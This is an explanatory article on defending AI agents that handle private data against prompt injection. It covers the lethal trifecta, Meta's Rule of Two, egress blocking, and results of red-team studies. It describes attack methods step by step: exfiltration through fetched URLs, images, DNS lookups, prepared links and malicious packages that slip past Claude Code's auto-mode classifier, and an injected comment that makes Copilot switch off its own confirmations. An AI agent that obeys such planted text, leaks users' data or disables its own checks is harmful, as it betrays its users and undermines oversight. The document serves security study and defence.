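# Removing external communication from AI agents that handle private data

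## How an AI agent can be made to leak private data

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or a code shell, to carry out a task. Many agents work with private data such as mailboxes, source code and customer records. The same agents often read untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have created. This content can contain instructions, and the model may follow them, including an instruction to send the private data to the attacker.

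One proposed remedy is to remove the agent's ability to communicate externally, without changing the model, so that a deceived agent cannot send out what it has read. In one well-known form of this idea, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication, which he named the "lethal trifecta". Another, Meta's Agents Rule of Two, allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three similar properties at a time.

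### Tools, context and sessions

An AI agent runs a model in a loop until the job is finished, whereas a chatbot takes a question and returns an answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, breaks the loop into three repeated steps: reasoning about the goal, choosing an action and observing the result.

The action is usually a tool call, which the model requests but does not carry out itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a Claude model produces a structured request, such as the name of a file-reading function and the path of a file. Ordinary software, run by the application's developer or by Anthropic, carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces either another request or a final answer. Every request passes through this software, which can block it.

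Agents often get their tools from MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for linking AI applications to outside systems, and an MCP server uses it to offer an outside service's functions to an agent. The protocol's documentation gives GitHub, Slack, calendars, databases and file systems as common examples. Some functions only read data, while others send messages, change files or write to databases. A user can attach several servers to one agent. Willison objects to MCP because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, which can give an agent a dangerous combination of abilities that nobody designed.

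A model's context window is its working memory, which holds everything it can refer to while writing a response. User messages, tool results and the model's replies accumulate there, including the response in progress. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million for several Claude models. In a very long run, the software may condense the older parts into a summary, which stays in the window as text.

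A session is one run of an agent with a single context window, so anything the agent reads can influence what it does later in that session. A new session starts with a new window, but some agents also carry a memory from one session to the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, describes an attack that used this memory in ChatGPT's Mac app. The app stored instructions from an untrusted document or website in its memory, and from then on it sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

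### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of a fetched web page all reach the model as one stream of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually label the parts. Tags mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and training teaches the model to give some of these roles more authority than others. The model should use a tool's output as information without following any instructions in it.

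But the tags are only more text in the same stream. To measure how much they affect a model, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to detect which tag surrounded a passage. They used identical passages under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they ran the classifiers on a conversation in which all the text carried the user's tag. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. Style had more effect than the tag, and attackers can choose the style of the text they write.

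Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent fix. In December 2025, David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model does not distinguish between instructions and data internally and only predicts the next token. Delimiters and role labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they are not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that prompt injection cannot be prevented perfectly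 in models that represent instructions and data in the same way.

Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a model asked to translate text instead followed an instruction in that text to abandon the task.

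In those first examples the attacker was the person typing, which is now called direct injection. In indirect injection the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the user's application later retrieves. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced this version in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, among other systems. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. The user may have no chance of noticing, because the instructions can be written in white text on a white background or in characters that do not display (Microsoft, 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*).

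### A minimal leak, step by step

Suppose an assistant has one tool that opens files in the user's folder and another that fetches web addresses. The folder contains a file of passwords.

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise a web page. The task does not need the folder, and an application that withheld it would have nothing to leak.
2. The model requests the page, the application fetches it, and its whole text enters the context window, including an instruction that the page's author wrote for AI agents. A filter that scans incoming text might catch the instruction here. An allowlist, meaning a list of the only destinations or actions permitted, would keep the page out if its site were not listed.
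3. The model follows the instruction as though the user had given it. Training the model to disregard commands in tool output works on this step, and so does marking the page's text as untrusted.
4. The model requests the password file and the application opens it. A rule that closes private files as soon as untrusted content has entered the session would stop the attack at this point.
5. The model requests a second web address, on a server that the attacker runs, with the passwords written into the address itself. The application fetches it. Several defences aim at this step: cutting off outbound requests, allowing only listed destinations, asking the user first, or information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and blocks actions that would send it where its label forbids.
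6. The attacker reads the passwords in the server's log. No defence is left, and the user may still receive a perfectly good summary.

The assistant in this example has no email and no tool designed to send data. It can still leak data through the tool that fetches pages, because requesting a page sends the requested address to the server.

Ye and colleagues tested almost exactly this set-up. Their agent had a command shell and a local file of secrets, and its task was to summarise a web page. An attack counted as a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Plain injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except one small open-weight model, where they succeeded 26% of the time. A stronger kind of injection, which imitated the model's own reasoning, succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. These were OpenAI models from 2025 that have since been superseded, so the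 percentages should not be read as current rates. The gap between the two kinds of injection seems more informative, because it shows that a model can resist nearly all the attacks its developers know about and still fail most of the time against one they had not thought of.

Vendors' accounts are consistent with that. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an injection that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was an email disguised as routine office correspondence, and it worked against ChatGPT in half of the test runs. OpenAI says most of the attacks it sees fail at step 3 because the model refuses. For the rest, it has a check at step 5 that looks for information from the conversation that is about to reach a third party. The check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

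Step 5 is an attractive place to intervene because defences at the other steps have drawbacks. Defences at steps 2 and 3 mostly depend on recognising a deception, which attackers can keep rewording. Defences at steps 1 and 4 deprive the agent of the data that often makes it useful. An agent that loses only its ability to communicate externally can still read the page and the file, and if it is fooled, the attacker learns nothing.

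### Ways out

Egress is outbound communication from the agent's environment, such as web requests, emails and calls to outside services. Exfiltration is moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it. Most egress is harmless, and much of it is part of the agent's job.

Some ways data can leave are easy to overlook. Microsoft describes leaks in which the model's answer includes an image whose address contains the stolen data. The user's browser, not the agent, sends the request when it tries to display the image. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. An attacker can also use a covert channel, learning one bit at a time by observing whether the agent used some tool.

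*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran the command "ping" without asking. Ping checks whether another computer is reachable, and it starts by looking up that computer's name in the internet's directory system. An attacker who runs the directory server for a domain sees every name looked up there, including any secrets written into the name.

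An agent can also leak data through its ordinary work, when a write action puts the data in an attacker-readable location. A write action is a tool call that creates or changes something outside the model, such as a comment, ticket reply, commit, document or message. An attacker-readable location is a place the agent can write to and the attacker can read, even if it is inside the organisation's own services. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists this one as *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. In its entry, an agent puts sensitive information into a seemingly legitimate email, document or customer record that the attacker controls.

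The categories overlap. An email to a stranger is both egress and a write action. A comment on a document in the company's own storage is a write action that travels over a connection the company has already approved, and any outside guest who can open the document can read the comment. If the agent leaks the data through such a comment instead of the second web request in step 5, a ban on web requests to unknown sites does not stop the leak.

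### Controls in code and controls by judgement

The defences in the worked example differ in what they rely on. Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely to succeed. In practice, deterministic defences are mostly enforced by ordinary code, while probabilistic ones mostly depend on a model's judgement.

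Some defences depend on a model's judgement. A system prompt can tell the model to ignore commands in documents, or a second model can screen incoming text. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique can insert a special character between all the words of an untrusted document so that the model can tell it apart, but the model still has to act on the marking. By contrast, a program that drops every request to an unlisted address applies the same rule whatever the web page contains, because it doesn't read the page.

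David C urges developers to focus on this second kind of safeguard, which limits what the system can do, and doubts that blocking known malicious phrases will achieve much, since they can be reworded endlessly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component, much as operating systems treat third-party programs. A "reference monitor" outside the model checks every security-relevant request against a policy before the request can proceed. For network traffic, this could be an egress proxy, a server through which all outbound requests must pass.

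However, code only enforces the rule that somebody wrote. In the ping case, the approval mechanism worked as designed, but its list of harmless commands was wrong. When a rule requires human approval, code can guarantee that the agent stops and asks, but the decision then rests with a person who may not understand the prompt.

Removing external communication is about as simple as a code-enforced rule can be, since it doesn't require judging whether a text is deceptive or what the user wanted. Its value depends on whether agents can still be useful without it, given that many of the tasks people give them involve looking something up or sending something. It also depends on whether the rule stops every leak, given that the agent can still write in places that other people read.

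## The lethal trifecta argument and whether its premise still holds

Willison's June 2025 article was advice for people who connect tools to language models. Set out as premises and a conclusion, Willison's argument is:

1. An agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally.
2. Language models follow instructions in the content they read, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from anyone else's.
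3. So an attacker who gets text in front of the agent can tell it to fetch the private data and send it out, and some of the time it will.
4. Nobody knows how to prevent this every time. A filter that stops most attacks still lets some through, and attackers will look for those.
5. Taking away any one of the three abilities breaks the path between the data and the attacker.
6. Conclusion: the only reliable protection is not to combine the three.

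Premise 5 is nearly true by definition, as long as "external communication" covers every route by which data could reach the attacker. Premises 2 and 4 describe how models behave and how good the defences are, which can both change.

In 2025, Willison supported the argument with a list of 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated theft of private data since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by closing the route the data had taken out. The argument's conclusion was mainly for people who combine tools from different sources, because they have no vendor to make such fixes for them. Willison thought that developers who control a whole application had other options, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which keeps communication but tracks where data may go.

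The argument also covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything out can still delete a file on an attacker's instructions. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), told a conference in June 2026 that the trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two were "helpful heuristics" but not complete defences. Fogel added that attacks had already worked with only two of the properties present, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Those attacks would count against premise 5 of Willison's argument only if they stole data.

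### Why Willison usually cuts the outbound connection

The argument leaves open which ability to remove. Private data is often the reason for having the agent, and untrusted content is hard to keep out, since anyone can send an email to an agent that reads a mailbox. That leaves communication, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, called "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system far less useful. Willison was commenting on the June 2026 launch of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests, and also liked that its restrictions were deterministic, with no AI system judging each case.

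Willison sometimes recommends limiting the damage from a theft instead of removing external communication. After researchers stole cloud credentials through Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, he recommended giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials would be of little value.

He defines external communication very broadly. It includes any tool that can make a web request, even if only to load an image, and any link that the user might click. Two cases in his collection show why the definition is so broad.

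In September 2025, Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported a leak from Salesforce's Agentforce. Malicious instructions arrived through a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, its answer included an image whose URL contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data in their server logs.

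The second case, from July 2026, involved a much tighter restriction. Claude's chat application could fetch a web address only if the user had typed it, its search tool had returned it, or a page it had already fetched linked to it. An attacker therefore could not have it write stolen data into a new address. But Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links for its letters in order. The attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the application from following links in fetched pages.

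The agent in that attack leaked the data by choosing among addresses that the attacker had prepared, without composing any itself. If external communication, the third ability, is defined broadly enough to include this, premise 5 holds, but an agent also loses more by giving up that ability, because ordinary browsing consists of choosing links.

### Why he calls 99% a failing grade

Vendors sell filters they advertise as catching 95% of attacks. Willison objects that 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web application security, and he later said the same of 99%. If 1% of attacks get through, someone trying to break in will find one of them.

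If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Reaching the same chance takes 59 attempts when *p* is 5% and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. Cutting the success rate tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which isn't much of an obstacle if an attempt is an email.

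Independence means that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next, as with repeated rolls of a die. Real attempts are only partly independent. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, but the attacker's text and the user's task may stay the same, and if the model always ignores a certain email, sending it 300 times achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, while one whom the defender notices and blocks will do worse.

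Figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 allow a rough check. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Without added safeguards and with the model's extended thinking on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, Shade would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios at least once. It broke 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, and the other 27 withstood all 200 attempts.

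Such clustering benefits the owner of any one agent, but it also means that a text that works once will probably work again. An attacker can put that text on a public page where many agents will read it, so the 300 attempts can be against different victims.

In September 2025 *The Economist* proposed a different standard, suggesting that AI engineers copy the Victorians, who overbuilt their bridges because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. Willison agreed that software built on language models resembles physical engineering in this way, but thought the approach wrong for security, where attackers look for the weakest part of a system.

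### Two meanings of "inherently exploitable"

Calling an agent with all three abilities inherently exploitable could mean that nobody can guarantee it will resist an attack, or that attacking it is easy. Willison made both claims in his article, writing that nobody could prevent the attack "100% reliably" and that an attacker could "easily trick" the agent.

The claim about guarantees still stands. The theoretical result in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* supports it for models that represent instructions and data in the same way, and no vendor has announced a model that is immune to prompt injection. A good test score could not refute the claim, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an evaluation can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken. A guarantee would have to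 come from the design of the system around the model.

Whether attacks are easy is a question for experiments, and the answer has changed since 2025.

### Twelve defences that failed in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues thought those results meant little because the developers had used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks too weak to be a serious test. A real attacker studies the defence and then designs an attack for it.

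The researchers built attacks that repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well each one did against the defended system, and used the scores to write better ones. One version used gradients, which are calculated from the model's internals and show which changes to the text would help. Another trained a language model to write attacks by reinforcement learning. A third used a language model to suggest mutations of the most successful earlier attacks. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to work.

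Success rates were above 90% for most of the 12. These are some of the results for defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks text by its source; repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
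| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any tool call it repeats | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows how MELON works |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a benchmark's fixed list, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

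The experiment favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues set no practical limit on computing power, and in the detector tests they let the attacking program see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally get. Some of the 12 defences were designed against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, so those results have little to do with stolen data. Still, the experiment strongly supported Willison's argument at the time. Several filters stopped fewer than one in ten attacks once the attacker had adapted, far below his "95%".

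### Old models and new wording

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim measured how much an attack's success depends on wording alone. Their simulated agent held a made-up secret and had instructions to send it only to one trusted server. Its task was to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. They ran each test with a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read the clean page and leaked it when it read the poisoned one.

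The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and four small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. All six are several generations old, so the results are limited evidence about agents in use now.

Rahman and Kim started with ten classes of attack:

- direct instructions
- instructions hidden in a page's code
- poisoned search results
- fake policy footers
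- instructions split into stages
- claims that a newer policy applied
- instructions in tool output
- encoded instructions
- social engineering
- attempts to steer the agent's choice of tool

GPT-4o leaked nothing in any of them. GPT-4o mini leaked in 10% of trials and Llama in 19.5%.

They then rewrote the last class. Some versions made the secret look like a routine technical part of the request, and others gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o now leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall and in every trial of two versions. Gemma's leak rate rose from 22% to 86%, while Mistral's hardly changed, from 26% to 27.5%.

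An attack's success depended heavily on its exact phrasing. Five paraphrases of one of the best attacks on GPT-4o had success rates from 0 to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would get at least one success about 96% of the time. But when Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings from scratch, none leaked the secret in 130 trials. So the attack was much easier for someone who already had a working template than for someone who had to invent one.

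They also tried some of the rewritten pages on the ChatGPT product, where all 48 valid trials failed. They could not tell why, but a different model, a filter or stricter standing instructions might have been responsible.

Rahman and Kim's results on defences are more relevant to current systems because these results depend less on the model. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing requests failed when instructions on the page made GPT-4o reverse the secret before sending it. An improved filter that could undo several encodings failed every time against an encoding it had not been built to handle. An allowlist of destinations let no leaks through, by construction, because it checked only the address of each request and not the content. It would also have blocked any legitimate request to an unlisted server.

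### How well current models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer.

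Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. Unlike real attackers, they could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

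Later models did better. Anthropic's July system card uses 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the competition, selected because they worked on several models. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

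Those attacks came from a fixed collection, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues distrust. Anthropic also reports tests with adaptive attackers, including tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on such agents running Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards had a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In July, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios broke only one scenario. Shade had optimised its attacks directly on those scenarios.

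The coding results are harder to interpret. Anthropic's February test found no successful attack on Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts. In the July test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, which suggests that the attacks had improved more than the model had. The rate against Opus 5 was only 0.56%. But Anthropic tested Opus 5 with attacks that Shade had learned by training on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

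More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack. In a test of browser agents without safeguards, professional attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios and against Mythos 5 in 71. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as more capable than Opus 5 in some areas, such as exploiting software flaws.

Coding agents that work through public bug reports may be an especially difficult case. An agent asked to fix an issue is supposed to do much of what the issue's text requests, so a malicious request is harder to distinguish from a legitimate one. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen, turned six real issues from two open-source projects into 696 malicious variants, and 79% of the attacks succeeded. That figure is an average across agents, and the rate for the most resistant model could be much lower.

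So attacks on the best-defended models are no longer easy in the sense Willison meant in 2025. A stranger with one email and no inside knowledge would usually fail. Against other widely used models, an attacker with 15 tries still has a reasonable chance of succeeding. More realistic evidence may come from a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on production agents. Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors, describes it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

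### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) presented the strongest challenge to premise 4, reporting that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Claude Code used to ask its user to approve most commands. Auto mode hands those decisions to other models, and in Anthropic's testing it caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

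1. When the agent reads a file, web page or other tool result, a detector scans the text for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning. The suspicious text still enters the context window.
2. The agent requests an action. If the action only reads or searches files, or if it edits files inside the project, it goes ahead without further checks. So do actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules.
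3. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, which is a separate language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it looks again and reasons at more length.
4. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

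The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so an attacker's text cannot reach it directly. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send a password file to an unknown server, the classifier receives only the user's request for a summary and the agent's attempt to upload passwords.

This is a selective restriction on external communication. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in and treats other destinations as possible leaks. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. It had also added a check on whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there.

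But the restriction depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. Anthropic reported that in early tests the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened it, reducing the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. These figures cover the classifier alone. An attack must first get the agent to attempt the action, so the success rate against the whole system should be lower.

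### What 720 failures can establish

Anthropic commissioned the August test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. The possible harms included data theft, financial fraud and stolen login details. The agents worked in Claude Code or in OpenAI's Codex, with identical browser tools.

Each of the three Claude models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, faced 720 attempts. Anthropic's wording could also mean 720 between them, but the other results show it was 720 each. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode had a success rate of 5.83%, which is 42 out of 720. The three Claude models with no safeguards averaged 0.09%, which is 2 out of 2,160, or three times 720.

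With every safeguard off, only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test therefore shows little about auto mode and is mainly evidence that the models could resist these particular attacks.

A run of failures can only put an upper limit on the true success rate. The usual method is to find the rate at which *n* failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. If 720 independent attempts all fail, the limit is about 0.4%. At that rate, 300 independent attempts would still produce at least one success about 71% of the time.

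But the 720 runs were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the limit is about 4%. The correct limit is probably between that and the limit for 720 independent runs, since a model's behaviour varies a little from run to run. Pooling the three models' results wouldn't help much, because the models faced the same scenarios and came from the same developer.

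Even these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the reported results, and nobody had tuned them against the newer models or auto mode. Nasr and colleagues obtained their high success rates by tuning attacks against the defences they tested, so the August test does not contradict their results. The closest evidence on how auto mode handles such attacks is the browser test in the Opus 5 system card. In that test, which Anthropic designed itself, professional attackers made ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios, and auto mode stopped all of them.

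### Malicious packages

Willison replied the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another, and said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop.

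The attack begins with a software package written by a stranger. The package's instructions tell developers to download some files with a second package before running the tests. The agent runs the second package, which reads whatever data it can find and sends it to the attacker.

The theft happens inside the downloaded program, after the decision to run it, so nothing the agent does here looks like sending data out. The classifier receives a request to make the tests pass and a command that appears to prepare for them. Auto mode has rules that could help. It blocks some kinds of untrusted code, and its exception for installing packages covers only those the project already lists. The classifier might therefore treat an unfamiliar package as suspicious, but it could infer what the program does only from its name and the circumstances.

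Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, which Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a general success rate, but they show that an attack outside the 72 scenarios could work more often than not, which is consistent with the clustering in Shade's results.

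Willison responded to Anthropic's figures by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A network block would stop the package attack at its last step. The agent would still be deceived, and the malicious program would still run and read the files, but the connection to the attacker's server would fail regardless of which program opened it or why.

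## Meta's Agents Rule of Two and its reliance on human approval

A network block guards only against theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, also covers damage, such as a deleted database or a changed setting. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
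- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Some tasks need all three. If such a task can't be split across sessions, the agent should not run autonomously and at a minimum needs supervision, through "human-in-the-loop approval or another reliable means of validation".

Meta took the idea from Willison's trifecta and from the Rule Of 2, a policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Willison explained in *Prompt injection* (2025) that the Chrome team's policy is about writing code that handles untrustworthy inputs.

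### Why a write inside the organisation counts

Property C in Meta's rule covers any change of state as well as the external communication in Willison's trifecta, so a write counts even if it stays inside the organisation. Property B is also wider, covering sensitive systems as well as private data. An assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and updates the account records therefore has all three of Meta's properties, even if it cannot contact anyone outside. To apply Willison's trifecta, a developer would first have to work out whether an attacker could read those records, and developers can get that wrong.

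The wider definition also covers attacks that steal nothing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses one against GitHub Copilot, whose agent mode asked the user before running terminal commands but edited project files, including its own settings file, without asking. A comment in a source file could therefore get the agent to switch off its own confirmations and then run a command, which in the published attack only opened a calculator. Willison's trifecta does not cover this sequence, but under Meta's rule the edit to the settings file already counts as C. Willison welcomed the addition for this reason, and thought the Rule of Two was the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection is dependable.

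### Email-Bot in three configurations

Meta illustrates the rule with an invented assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot reads spam (A), can open the inbox (B) and can send new emails (C). A developer can restrict any one of these.

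In the BC configuration, Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which keeps the spam out of its context window. The user gets no help with mail from strangers, which may need sorting most. A trustworthy sender also doesn't guarantee safe text, since the spam would still get through if a friend forwarded it or someone sent it from a friend's hijacked account.

The AC configuration removes the bot's access to anything sensitive, for instance by running it in a test environment, where an injection can succeed without doing harm. But an email assistant that can't see real email is useful mainly to its developers.

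In the AB configuration, Email-Bot reads everything but can send new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, so it can no longer answer strangers on its own. A list of trusted recipients stops the bot from forwarding the inbox to the attacker, even if the model tries to follow the injected instructions. It does not stop the bot from sending phishing messages to the user's friends, another attack that Meta mentions, because the friends would presumably be on the list. A person who checks drafts could catch both attacks, but only by reading every draft carefully.

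### Three more examples, and what AB leaves in place

Meta's other examples are also hypothetical. The last column below is an inference from the restrictions.

| Agent | Configuration | Restriction on the third property | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | AB | The user confirms every action, such as a reservation or a deposit; the agent visits only addresses that trusted sources returned, and none it constructed itself | Bookings while the user is away; pages the agent can reach only by writing an address |
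| Web research assistant | AC | The browser runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without the user's logged-in sessions; the agent has little private information beyond the first prompt | Subscriptions, account pages and research that draws on the user's own files |
| Internal coding agent | BC | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent can read it; people review items the filter blocked by mistake | Public bug reports, web documentation and other outside text, unless someone clears it |

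None of the restrictions removes a property completely. The research assistant still receives the user's prompt, so someone who asks about treatments for an illness gives it private data in the first message. Meta deals with this by having the agent tell users how their data might be shared. The coding agent's filter controls what enters the context window, but not what an outside developer's package does once the agent runs it, which was the weakness in Willison's example of the malicious test files.

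The AB designs are the most relevant to removing external communication, but both still communicate. Email-Bot sends mail, and the travel assistant fetches pages and makes bookings. Meta has limited C to certain destinations or to actions that a person approves. The travel assistant's limit on addresses resembles the one in Claude's chat application, which Ayush Paul defeated with prepared links. Whether the travel assistant could leak data the same way depends on whether a page found by search counts as a trusted source.

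Approval also makes AB hard to distinguish from the rule's fallback, which is human supervision for agents with all three properties. An Email-Bot that asks before every email has untrusted input, private data and a means of sending, yet Meta classes it as AB. Its safety depends on the judgement of the person approving the emails.

### Switching within a session

An agent can sometimes switch configurations within a session. In Meta's example, it starts in AC and uses the internet, then makes a one-way switch to B by disabling communication when it accesses internal systems. Meta leaves out the details and advises developers to focus on preventing an attack from completing the path from A through B to C.

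The web pages remain in the context window after the switch, so the agent is now in AB and could still follow an instruction on one of those pages. The developer therefore has to remove more than the internet connection, because an agent that could still edit internal records or post to a shared ticket would have all three properties. The agent's answers also must not contain images that the user's browser would load from an outside server.

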